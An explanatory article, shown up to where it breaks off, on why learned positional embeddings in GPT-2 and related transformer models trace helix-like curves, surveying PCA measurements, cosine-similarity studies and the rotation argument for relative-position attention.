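# Curved structure of learned positional embeddings in transformer language models

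## How transformers are told where a token stands

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its central operation, attention, compares these vectors but does not depend on their order, so designers usually supply the order separately. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses learned positional embeddings for this. It learns one vector for each position during training and adds it to the vector of the token at that position.

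These position vectors, plotted in order of position, trace a smooth curve that occupies only a few of the available dimensions. In several models the curve looks like a helix. Yedidia (2023) plotted it for nine GPT-2 models in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* but did not explain its cause. Researchers have since proposed several causes. They also disagree about whether the models use the curve in their computations, and about how much of the helix comes from the method of plotting.

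### Attention and word order

Each token has a vector, and every layer of the network adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth it equals the original input vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so a position vector added at the input stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

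Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head has two trained matrices, here Q and K. Multiplying token i's vector xᵢ by Q gives a "query", and multiplying token j's vector xⱼ by K gives a "key". The inner product of the two (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the query-key score:

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

In practice, models also divide the score by a constant. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average information from the other tokens, then adds the result to token i's stream. A high score means that token i "attends to" token j.

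GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation to the stream vector before each layer uses it. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and offset to each entry. After the division, every 768-entry vector has length √768, or about 27.7, so the layer receives the vector's direction but not its original length.

Without position vectors, a transformer computes the same output for each word whatever order the words are in. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, use the example "the cat chases the dog". If "cat" and "dog" change places, the vector for "cat" stays the same, and so does the collection of vectors with which attention compares it. The scores, weights and weighted average are therefore unchanged, so the output for "cat" moves with the word but keeps the same content. The next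 layer starts from the same vectors in a different order, so the same is true of every layer. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, concludes that such a network cannot solve any task whose answer depends on word order.

Cirrincione states the theorem for every transformer without a positional signal, but the proof covers only attention in which every token can attend to every other. GPT-2 has a causal mask, which breaks the symmetry by letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, "cat" can draw on one earlier word in "the cat chases the dog" but four in "the dog chases the cat". Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. When they removed the position encoding from only the masked attention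 of a translation model, its score fell only from 34.71 to 34.49. Others have trained language models that have a causal mask and no position encoding at all, a result that *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes to the same broken symmetry. GPT-2 therefore gets position information directly from the position vectors at the input and indirectly from the mask, through successive layers.

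### Learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, has a table of 1,024 position vectors with 768 entries each. Write eᵢ for the vector of the token at position i and pᵢ for the position vector. The residual stream then starts as eᵢ + pᵢ, and putting this sum into the query-key score of the first layer gives four terms, which Dufter and colleagues set out:

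score(i, j) = (Q eᵢ) · (K eⱼ) + (Q eᵢ) · (K pⱼ) + (Q pᵢ) · (K eⱼ) + (Q pᵢ) · (K pⱼ)

The last term contains no words at all. Once training ends it is a fixed table of preferences between positions, and the shape of the position curve bears on it most directly. (In GPT-2, layer normalisation blurs the split a little, because it divides each summed vector by a number that depends on token and position together.)

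The original transformer of 2017 did without training for its positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, computed each position vector from sines and cosines:

PE(i, 2k) = sin(ωₖ i)

PE(i, 2k+1) = cos(ωₖ i)

ωₖ = 10000^(−2k/d)

Here i is the position, d is the number of entries in the vector (512 in their standard model) and k numbers the pairs of entries. Each pair behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand completes a turn in about six positions and the slowest in roughly 60,000. Over a text of 1,024 tokens, the slowest hand covers about a sixtieth of its circle, which is nearly a straight line.

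In the sinusoidal encoding, a step of r positions rotates the k-th sine-cosine pair by the angle ωₖr, regardless of the starting position. Vaswani and colleagues chose this formula because they guessed that this property would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position ("three tokens back") instead of absolute position ("token 57"). The inner product of the vectors for positions i and j also depends only on the distance between the positions, since sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b) and each pair therefore contributes cos(ωₖ(i − j)). Dufter and colleagues caution that the attention score can lose this property because it multiplies the two vectors by different matrices, Q and K, before comparing them. The same caution applies to learned vectors.

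Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. They kept the sinusoidal version because it might extend to texts longer than those in training, whereas a learned table has no vectors for positions past its last row.

Rotary encoding (RoPE), which the research group EleutherAI helped popularise in 2021, rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to position and adds nothing to the input. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

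### From a table of vectors to a shape

Nobody can look at 768 dimensions directly, so the usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from all the vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The explained variance of a direction is its share of the total variation.

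Eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 show how this works. Number them 0 to 7, with 45 degrees between neighbours. Their Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs, and because every point lies at distance 1 from the centre, each entry is the cosine of the angle between two points (0.7 stands for 0.707):

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
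| **0** | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **1** | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| **3** | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 |
| **4** | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| **5** | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **7** | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

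The table alone is enough to rebuild the circle. The method looks for eigenvectors, lists of eight numbers that the matrix only stretches when it multiplies them. One is the list of the points' horizontal coordinates: 1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7, 0, 0.7. Multiplying it by the top row gives 1 + ½ + 0 + ½ + 1 + ½ + 0 + ½ = 4, four times the list's first entry. The other rows stretch their entries by the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 4. The list of vertical coordinates is another eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and the matrix turns any list perpendicular to both into zeros. The eigenvalues add up to 8, so each of the two components explains half of the variance. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives back the coordinates.

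If the circle lay in a tilted plane inside a 768-dimensional space, the inner products and the result would be the same, because the Gram matrix determines the shape of a set of points but not its orientation. Real position vectors do not fit exactly in a plane or any other low-dimensional space, so their remaining eigenvalues are small rather than zero, and the first few components explain less than 100 per cent of the variance. For GPT-2 small, Yedidia put the figure at about 90 per cent for three components. Cirrincione runs the procedure in the other direction, computing a Gram matrix from statistical distances between the words typical of each position and then building position vectors from it.

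The table has another feature that matters for position. Along every diagonal that runs down to the right, the value stays the same: the entries for points 0 and 1, for 1 and 2, and for 2 and 3 are all 0.7. Moving both points along by one step leaves the inner product as it was, so it depends only on how far apart the points are. This is translation symmetry, and for position vectors it means that positions 10 and 13 stand in the same relation as positions 500 and 503. (On the circle, points 0 and 7 are neighbours too, because the circle closes. Translation symmetry does not require that, and a text does not close.)

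The main diagonal of a Gram matrix holds the squared lengths of the vectors, so the matrix can have full translation symmetry only if all the vectors are equally long. Points on a straight line do not meet this condition. For the points 1, 2 and 3 on a ruler, the inner product of the first two is 2 and that of the last two is 6, although both pairs are the same distance apart.

A helix lies between the circle and the line. It is a curve that turns at a constant rate in one plane while advancing along a further axis, like the thread of a screw:

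h(i) = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci)

where r is the radius, ω the angle turned per position and c the advance per position. The inner product of two of its points is r² cos(ω(i − j)) + c²ij. The turning part is constant along diagonals and the advancing part is not. The squared distance between the points, 2r²(1 − cos(ω(i − j))) + c²(i − j)², depends only on i − j. A perfect helix thus has translation symmetry in its distances, but in its inner products only approximately, and only where the total advance is small beside the radius.

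A helix is one-dimensional because a single number, the position, is enough to locate any point on it, but it needs a three-dimensional space to contain it. A circle is also one-dimensional and needs two dimensions, while the 2017 encoding traces a one-dimensional path through as many as 512. Descriptions of GPT-2's position curve as "low-dimensional" refer to the space it occupies, since the curve stays mostly within a few dimensions, although 768 are available.

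### What the design leaves open

The sinusoidal formula gives neighbouring positions similar encodings. GPT-2 instead learns its position table, which its code, in a copy on DagsHub, fills before training with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. Two rows therefore start out almost perpendicular, whether they represent positions 7 and 8 or positions 7 and 800 (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04 in size). Training then adjusts the rows to improve next-token prediction. The training objective has no term that compares rows, and the model uses a row's number only to look up that row.

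Theory guarantees little more. Cirrincione gives a proof that the best attainable position table has a different vector for every position. The proof holds the rest of the network fixed and assumes, among other things, that the task depends on word order and that different positions tend to hold different words. One step also replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is valid only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that the vectors are distinct, which is already true of the random table before training. Cirrincione also conjectures that nearby positions get nearby vectors, assuming that they have similar word statistics, but proves this only for an idealised kind of training in which the network responds linearly to changes in its parameters.

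GPT-2's design therefore allows its 1,024 position vectors to be scattered, and does not explain why training arranges them in a curve.

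## The measured shape of learned position vectors

When plotted against position, many of the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's position vectors rise and fall smoothly, roughly like a sine wave, whereas scattered vectors would produce jagged lines. Yedidia credits an earlier Reddit post with this observation. The waves are large in only a cluster of the entries, and the rest stay close to zero.

In GPT-2, the similarity between whole position vectors also rises and falls periodically with position, as it does in the sinusoidal encoding. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of position vectors in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. BERT (Google,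 2018) and its retrained variant RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so they have no causal mask. In these two models, nearby positions had similar vectors, but there was no regular pattern at longer range.

Wang and Chen also tested whether a linear formula could recover the position number from the vector. They took 512 positions from each model, fitted the formula on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every position. Separately, they trained a linear classifier to predict the order of two positions from their vectors.

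| Position vectors | Average error in position | Errors in judging order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 0.0 | 5.08% |

The first column tests smoothness because it uses held-out positions. Each vector has 768 entries and the formula was fitted to about 410 positions, so it could have matched those positions exactly even if the vectors were random. It can predict the held-out positions only if their vectors follow the same pattern as their neighbours' vectors. In GPT-2, it predicts them to within about one position. This is also evidence against a closed circle, since any linear formula rises along one half of a circle and falls along the other.

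BERT's vectors contain some information about absolute position, since guessing the middle position every time would give an average error of 128, nearly four times BERT's. Wang and Chen's conclusion that the vectors do not capture absolute position is therefore too strong.

### The helix in GPT-2

*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* linked the waves and the periodic similarity to a single shape. Yedidia ran PCA on the position table of GPT-2 small, leaving out position 0, and plotted the remaining vectors along the first three components. The points formed a helix, with early positions at one end and late positions at the other. A helix explains the waves because each entry of the original vectors is approximately a weighted sum of the three coordinates, two of which are waves. It explains the periodic similarity because the cosine similarity of two positions rises each time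 the curve comes round to the same side.

The plots covered nine models: OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2 and five versions trained by Stanford University. All but GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, gave a clear helix. Yedidia described the GPT-2 XL curve as only a little helix-like and did not explain the difference.

The eight clear cases also differ from one another. Three components account for more of the variance in the OpenAI models than in the Stanford models, whose helices are shakier and have more turns. The GPT-2 design therefore does not fix the number of turns. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the private collection of web pages that OpenAI used. Yedidia knew of no other difference in training, but the comparison does not establish that the data caused the difference in shape.

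The three plotted dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors. Later measurements of more components show that some of the remaining tenth is also orderly.

### Pairs of waves in BERT and ALBERT

The most systematic measurements are of BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT whose position and word vectors have only 128 entries. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, ran PCA separately on the position vectors and the word vectors of twelve BERT and ALBERT models. The table gives the share of variance in the leading components of the position vectors. The last two columns give the number of components needed to reach half the variance, first for position vectors and then for word vectors.

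| Model | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Half of variance: position | Half of variance: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| albert-base-v1 | 50% | 69% | 99% | 4 | 37 |
| albert-base-v2 | 44% | 67% | 100% | 4 | 39 |
| albert-large-v1 | 45% | 63% | 95% | 4 | 34 |
| albert-large-v2 | 40% | 61% | 96% | 4 | 39 |
| albert-xlarge-v1 | 34% | 51% | 88% | 5 | 27 |
| albert-xlarge-v2 | 31% | 49% | 89% | 6 | 33 |
| albert-xxlarge-v1 | 27% | 41% | 68% | 7 | 39 |
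| albert-xxlarge-v2 | 29% | 44% | 72% | 6 | 39 |
| bert-base-uncased | 25% | 38% | 62% | 8 | 185 |
| bert-base-cased | 28% | 42% | 64% | 7 | 164 |
| bert-large-uncased | 23% | 33% | 53% | 10 | 238 |
| bert-large-cased | 27% | 41% | 65% | 7 | 198 |
| Sinusoidal encoding (128 entries) | 28% | 37% | 52% | 10 | – |

In every model the position vectors need far fewer components than the word vectors. However, none of the twelve models has more than half of its position-vector variance in the top three components, compared with about 90 per cent in GPT-2 small. The BERT figures are close to those of the fixed sinusoidal encoding, so BERT's position vectors are low-dimensional only in comparison with its word vectors. In both versions of ALBERT, the share of variance in the top three components falls with each increase in model size, even though the position vectors always have 128 entries.

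Wennberg and Henter then plotted the components against position. In the models they show, the first ten are smooth waves that come in pairs of similar frequency, like a sine and a cosine, so each pair traces a circle. In albert-base-v2, the strongest frequencies correspond to 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the model's 512 positions, or one turn every 512, 102, 34 and 10 positions. A plot of its top two components is nearly one complete circle.

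The ALBERT curve therefore winds in several planes at once, at different speeds. The sinusoidal encoding does this too, but in ALBERT training has put most of the variance into a few planes with low frequencies. The curve is not strictly a helix, which turns in only one plane as it advances along a straight axis. It can look like one in a three-dimensional plot, however, because a wave that covers only part of its cycle is nearly straight and can be mistaken for the helix's axis.

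The paired waves also give the Gram matrix its translation symmetry, and each pair of equally strong waves adds to it, as in the sinusoidal encoding. When Wennberg and Henter rebuilt the matrix for albert-base-v2 from its top 1, 2, 6 and 10 components, the diagonal bands appeared after only a few components.

This evidence for periodic structure comes mainly from ALBERT. For BERT, Wang and Chen found similarity only between near neighbours, and a visible break at position 128. They attribute the break to BERT's two-stage training, which used texts of 128 tokens and then texts of 512. When they trained a reduced version of RoBERTa without the two stages, its similarities looked like BERT's but had no break.

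### Positions that leave the curve

In the circular plot of albert-base-v2, two points lie away from the rest: positions 0 and 511, the first and the last. Wennberg and Henter explain them by the way BERT-type models format their input. Position 0 always holds a special start token, CLS, so the network only ever receives the sum

z₀ = e(CLS) + p₀

where e(CLS) is the token vector and p₀ the position vector. Adding any vector v to p₀ and subtracting it from e(CLS) leaves z₀ unchanged, and with it every prediction. The training data determine the sum but not how it divides into two parts, so p₀ can end up almost anywhere. Other positions hold thousands of different tokens, which must all work with the same position vector.

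They give the same explanation for position 511, which always holds a separator token, SEP. The argument is weaker here because BERT-type models also put a separator between two passages and at the end of shorter texts, so changing its token vector would alter the input at those places too. The last position vector is still unusual because it is paired with only one token.

GPT-2 has outliers at positions 0 and 1023. Yedidia relates the first to the end-of-text marker that users commonly place before a prompt, but GPT-2 has no fixed token at the end of its input to account for the second. Position 0 also has a special role inside the network. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) note that a large share of attention goes to the first token, which earlier researchers described as a "null token", and they leave this token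 out of their measurements. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed every token in GPT-2's vocabulary to the model as the first token. On average, the vectors at position 0 became far longer in the middle layers than those at other positions. The network needs some way to recognise position 0 to treat it so differently, and an unusual position vector would provide one.

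Yedidia had no explanation for position 1023, but the causal mask may explain it. The mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position's vector can affect only the prediction of the token that follows. If OpenAI's training code cut text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and predicted only tokens inside the block, the last position had no token to predict. Its vector would then have received no training signal and stayed near its random starting value. Nobody has confirmed this from the training code, which is not public.

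The early positions depart from the curve more gradually. In the OpenAI models, the early end of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia removed the first 100 positions and repeated the PCA, the fraying disappeared and three components explained substantially more of the variance. A separate PCA of those 100 positions showed that the early vectors are further apart in the OpenAI models. Removing the same positions from the Stanford models made very little difference, so an explanation of the helix does not also have to explain the fraying.

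### Lengths and overlap with token vectors

The vectors for the first 100 positions also differ in length from the later ones. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the length of every position vector in GPT-2 small, medium and large. After about position 100, the lengths vary only moderately, so most of the vectors lie near a sphere centred on the origin.

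GPT-2's position vectors therefore have nearly equal lengths, as full translation symmetry requires. A helix that advanced far along a straight axis through the origin would have its ends much further from the origin than its middle, so GPT-2's curve must either advance a short way compared with its distance from the origin or bend as it goes.

Gibson also compared the position vectors with the token vectors and found them almost perpendicular. The largest cosine similarity was 0.15, for a "glitch token", one of the rare tokens on which language models behave erratically. Yedidia had already found that GPT-2 small's token vectors have little of their length in the three dimensions that hold most of the position curve. Adding a position vector to a token vector therefore mixes them less than one might expect, because the two kinds of vector vary mostly in different directions.

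Together, near-constant length and near-perpendicularity reduce the mixing of token and position that layer normalisation causes in GPT-2's first layer. The divisor is close to proportional to the length of e + p, which for perpendicular vectors is

|e + p| = √(|e|² + |p|²)

If |p| is the same constant C at every position, the divisor depends only on the token, so the layer scales a given word's vector by the same amount wherever the word appears. The approximation is good even in the worst case, where a cosine of 0.15 changes the length of the sum by at most about 7 or 8 per cent. Gibson suggests that training favours stable lengths for this reason. The measurements are consistent with that but do not test it, since they come only from finished models.

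### The curve in later layers

The position table belongs to the input. To find out whether the curve survives further into the network, Song and Zhong split the residual-stream vector h(c, t) of the token at position t in text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The average vector over all texts and positions is μ. The positional mean, pos(t), is the average of the vectors at position t over many texts, minus μ. The context mean, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains of a vector after subtracting μ, pos(t) and ctx(c), and it includes most of the information about the particular token.

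Suppose each vector were a single number and there were two texts of two tokens each, one with values 1 and 5 and the other with values 3 and 7. The overall average is 4. The first positions average 2 and the second positions average 6, so subtracting the overall average gives positional means of −2 and 2. The texts average 3 and 5, which gives context means of −1 and 1. Each value equals the overall average plus its positional and context means, so the residuals are zero.

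At the input, averaging over enough text makes the token part of h nearly the same at every position, so the positional mean is close to the position vector itself, shifted so that the average over positions is zero. Later layers have no table of position vectors, so the positional mean takes its place.

Song and Zhong applied the method to 6,400 text samples and averaged two measures over the layers. One counts the directions in which the positional mean stands out from noise. The other, the relative norm, is the size of the positional mean along its strongest direction divided by the size of the full vectors, with μ removed, along their strongest direction. A relative norm near 1 means that the strongest variation in the full vectors is positional, but position may still account for much less than all of the variation.

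| Model | Text | Directions above noise | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| NanoGPT | Shakespeare | 7.9 | 0.66 |

NanoGPT here is a six-layer, GPT-2-style character-level model that Song and Zhong trained on Shakespeare. GPT-2's positional means form a smooth spiral across successive layers when plotted along two principal components, while BERT's form a more complicated circular shape.

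The curve changes with depth very differently in GPT-2 and BERT, which the averages don't show. The next table adds the stable rank, which is the total variance of the positional mean divided by the variance in its strongest direction. A circle has a stable rank of 2 because its variance splits equally between two directions. All figures are for OpenWebText, and layer 0 is the input.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
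|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, relative norm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| BERT, relative norm | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, stable rank | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.91 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| BERT, stable rank | 9.19 | 4.10 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 2.22 | 2.15 |

GPT-2 starts with a strong, compact curve, keeps it through most of the network and loses it near the end. Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because its output feeds directly into the prediction. BERT starts with a positional signal spread over many directions, and its layers concentrate and strengthen it. BERT's table alone is therefore a poor indicator of how compactly the network represents position in its middle layers.

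GPT-2's stable rank of about 2 is compatible with the count of 11 or more directions above noise. The stable rank depends mostly on the strongest directions, while the count includes every direction above noise, however weak. Both results fit a curve that has most of its variance in two or three directions and small but regular movements in several others.

The positional means also change slowly from one position to the next. Song and Zhong broke the table of cosine similarities between these means into waves of increasing frequency. In GPT-2, the lowest ten frequencies in each direction of the table accounted for 99.5 per cent of its energy, compared with 84.0 per cent in NanoGPT and 70.2 per cent in BERT. They ran this test on text unlike each model's training data, using computer code for GPT-2 and BERT and Wikipedia articles for NanoGPT. The curve is therefore not just an average of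 the particular passages used.

GPT-2's early layers must write a positional signal of their own, which is larger than the original position vectors and also follows a smooth curve. Song and Zhong tested whether the curve persists only because the residual stream still contains the original vectors. They passed a sequence of random tokens through GPT-2 and found that the average vector was about 11 times longer after the first layer than at the input, and about 110 times longer at the end. Its cosine similarity to the input vector was close to zero from the first layer on. The original position vector may still be in the residual stream, but it is too small a part to explain why the positional mean remains among the strongest components.

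Two other groups found similar curves by averaging. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) averaged the vectors at each position after a transformer's encoder over 1,000 sentences and found a compact helix that left 125 dimensions free for other information. In that network, the positional signal occupied far fewer dimensions after the encoder than at the input. The number of dimensions also fell in BERT.

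Ning and colleagues passed 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2. They scaled the vectors from the middle layers to length 1, averaged them over passages and layers, and reduced the averages to six dimensions. Position followed a clear pattern in plots of all 15 pairs of dimensions. The plotted points are averaged residual-stream vectors, not rows of the position table, although the paper presents them as GPT-2's positional embeddings. It is also unclear which size of GPT-2 they used, because they name GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 small. The plots show that the curve in the middle layers extends beyond three dimensions. Their plots for LLaMA, which uses rotary encoding, had a clear pattern only in the leading dimensions.

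### Models without a clear curve

GPT-2's position vectors have an unusually regular shape. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) examined cosine similarities in two other model families with learned position tables: OPT, a set of general language models from Meta, and Galactica, which Meta trained on academic papers. They plotted the similarity for every pair of positions and the average similarity at each distance.

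Of the five OPT models Luo and Love examined, only the one with 350 million parameters had periodic similarity like GPT-2's. The models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters did not. Among the Galactica models, those with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters had a periodic pattern, while similarity in the 6.7-billion model came closer to falling steadily with distance. A model trained on Python code also had periodic patterns, but they differed from GPT-2's.

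Size alone does not explain these results. Larger models tend to have less periodic structure, consistent with GPT-2 XL's weak helix and the falling variance shares in ALBERT, but OPT-125M lacks the pattern even though the larger OPT-350M has it. The OPT models share a basic design and training data, so any explanation that treats periodic vectors as a necessary result of either has to account for why only some of these models have them.

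Luo and Love list GPT-2 "(all sizes)" among the models with exaggerated oscillations, whereas Yedidia identifies GPT-2 XL as the one without a clear helix. Both can be true because cosine similarity uses all the dimensions of the vectors, so it can be periodic when the rotation is spread over several pairs of components. A three-dimensional plot would then miss much of the rotation. Separately, PCA may exaggerate waves in smooth data. Neither source quantifies the strength of the pattern in GPT-2 XL, so they show only that its similarity is periodic and its three-component plot is not a clean helix.

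A more recent exception comes from *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), which compares two versions of NeoBERT, a modern BERT-type model. One version adds learned position vectors to the token vectors in the usual way. The top two components of its position vectors hold only 23.4 per cent of the variance, and less than 0.2 per cent of their power is at low frequencies, so neighbouring positions do not lie along a slow, smooth curve in these components. The other version keeps position in a separate space of 48 dimensions. There the top two components hold 94.1 per cent of the variance, and each has at least 98 per cent of its power in the four lowest frequency bins.

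Part of the large difference between the two versions may come from the smaller space, since variance has fewer dimensions to spread across when there are only 48. The version with added vectors is the closer comparison with GPT-2, and it shows that a trained position table does not have to form a slow curve.

The table below lists the results for learned position vectors. The NanoGPT row describes positional means averaged over the layers, and "periodic" refers to cosine similarity between positions.

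| Model | Measured shape | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Clear helix; about 90% of variance in three components | Yedidia |
| GPT-2 medium and large | Clear helix | Yedidia |
| GPT-2 XL | Only slightly helix-like in three components; periodic | Yedidia; Luo and Love |
| Five Stanford GPT-2 models | Shakier helix with more loops | Yedidia |
| Eight ALBERT models | 27–50% of variance in three components; paired waves in the models plotted | Wennberg and Henter |
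| Four BERT models | 23–28% of variance in three components | Wennberg and Henter |
| BERT | Similarity only at short range; break at position 128 | Wang and Chen |
| RoBERTa | Similarity at short range; not periodic | Wang and Chen |
| NanoGPT (Shakespeare) | About eight directions above noise; mostly low frequencies | Song and Zhong |
| OPT-350M | Periodic, similar to GPT-2 | Luo and Love |
| OPT-125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No periodic pattern like GPT-2's | Luo and Love |
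| Galactica-125M and 1.3B | Periodic | Luo and Love |
| Galactica-6.7B | Closer to a steady fall with distance | Luo and Love |
| NeoBERT with added position vectors | 23.4% of variance in two components; high frequencies | *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* |

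## First explanation: a helix lets attention work with relative position

GPT-2 receives some words in pieces. For example, it receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian" (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025). To put the word back together, an attention head at "tarian" must get information from the token just before it, whether the word is at position 7 or position 700. Common phrases and much of grammar also depend on how far apart words are.

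The model's input contains only absolute positions. The model could in principle learn to attend from position 7 to 6, from 8 to 7, and so on for more than a thousand separate pairs. According to the first explanation, it learns a simpler solution in which one fixed linear map can extract distance from the position vectors. A commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that a single rotation of the query and key vectors could express "look back N tokens" at every position, perhaps with a different N in each head.

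### A shift along the helix is one rotation

Start from the formula for a helix:

p(i) = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci)

Write (x, y, z) for the coordinates of p(i). The addition formulas for sine and cosine then give the coordinates of p(i + k):

x′ = x cos ωk − y sin ωk

y′ = x sin ωk + y cos ωk

z′ = z + ck

This is a rotation by the angle ωk in one plane, plus a step of length ck along the axis. None of the coefficients depends on the position i, so the same operation moves every point of the helix forward by k positions.

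An attention head can use this to look back k tokens. Let its key matrix K drop the third coordinate and keep the other two. Let its query matrix Q also drop the third coordinate, and turn the other two backwards by ωk. The query from position i and the key from position j are then

query = (r cos ω(i − k), r sin ω(i − k))

key = (r cos ωj, r sin ωj)

and their inner product is

score(i, j) = r² cos(ω(i − j − k))

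The attention score depends only on the distance i − j and is highest when that distance is k. With k = 1, position 7 attends most to position 6 and position 700 to position 699, with the same score in both cases. Rotary encoding builds this rotation into the attention score.

Conversely, suppose a single matrix must map every position vector to the next, over an unlimited range of positions, and the vectors may neither grow without limit nor shrink towards zero. The vectors must then be sums of steady rotations, possibly with a constant vector added. A model that had to meet these conditions would therefore learn sines and cosines. The argument does not determine their frequencies or how many there are. It also does not explain the axis of the helix, since the head above discards that coordinate.

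### Why a straight line is not enough

Another commenter asked what a helix offers that a straight line does not. A line also has a shift that is the same everywhere: moving k positions forward always adds the same vector. The difficulty lies in how attention compares vectors. On a line, any query-key score has the form

score(i, j) = A + Bi + Cj + Dij

where the trained matrices set the four constants. For a fixed query position i, this is a linear function of j with slope C + Di. A linear function has its maximum at one end of its range, so the head's positional preference is strongest either for the first token of the text or for the current token. The previous token can never come out on top.

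Behind this is the relation between inner products and distances:

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b

If all the keys have the same length, as they do on a circle around the origin, the key with the largest inner product with the query is also the one closest to it. A head can therefore select a key by rotating the query to that key's position. On a line, the keys differ in length, so a long key far from the query can have a larger inner product than a short one right next to it.

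A line does support one kind of relative attention, a preference for recent tokens that depends only on distance. If D is zero and C is positive, each step back lowers the score by C, so after the softmax, the attention weight falls by a constant factor per step. ALiBi gives a model the same preference without position vectors by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to distance.

Layer normalisation complicates the comparison, as commenters on the helix post also noted. Rescaled to equal length, the points of a line through the origin collapse onto two opposite points. A line that misses the origin becomes an arc of less than half a circle, on which a head could produce a peak. But equal steps in position cover unequal angles on such an arc, so one rotation would mean one token back in some parts of the text and several tokens back in others. (In GPT-2 the effect is milder,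 because the layer normalises the sum of the token and position vectors.)

### How fast the curve has to turn

The formula guarantees a peak at distance k but not a sharp one. The softmax converts a score difference of 2 into a weight ratio of e², about 7.4, which is a reasonable standard for singling out one token from its neighbours. The scores for distances k and k + 1 differ by

r²(1 − cos ω) ≈ r²ω²/2

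With r = 1 and one turn every 512 tokens, ω is 0.0123 and the difference is about 0.000075. The head can enlarge the difference by scaling up its matrices. The next table gives the gain, the factor by which the head must multiply the score to make the difference 2.

| Tokens per turn | Difference between distances k and k + 1 | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.000075 | about 27,000 |
| 102 | 0.0019 | about 1,100 |
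| 34 | 0.017 | about 120 |
| 10 | 0.19 | about 10 |

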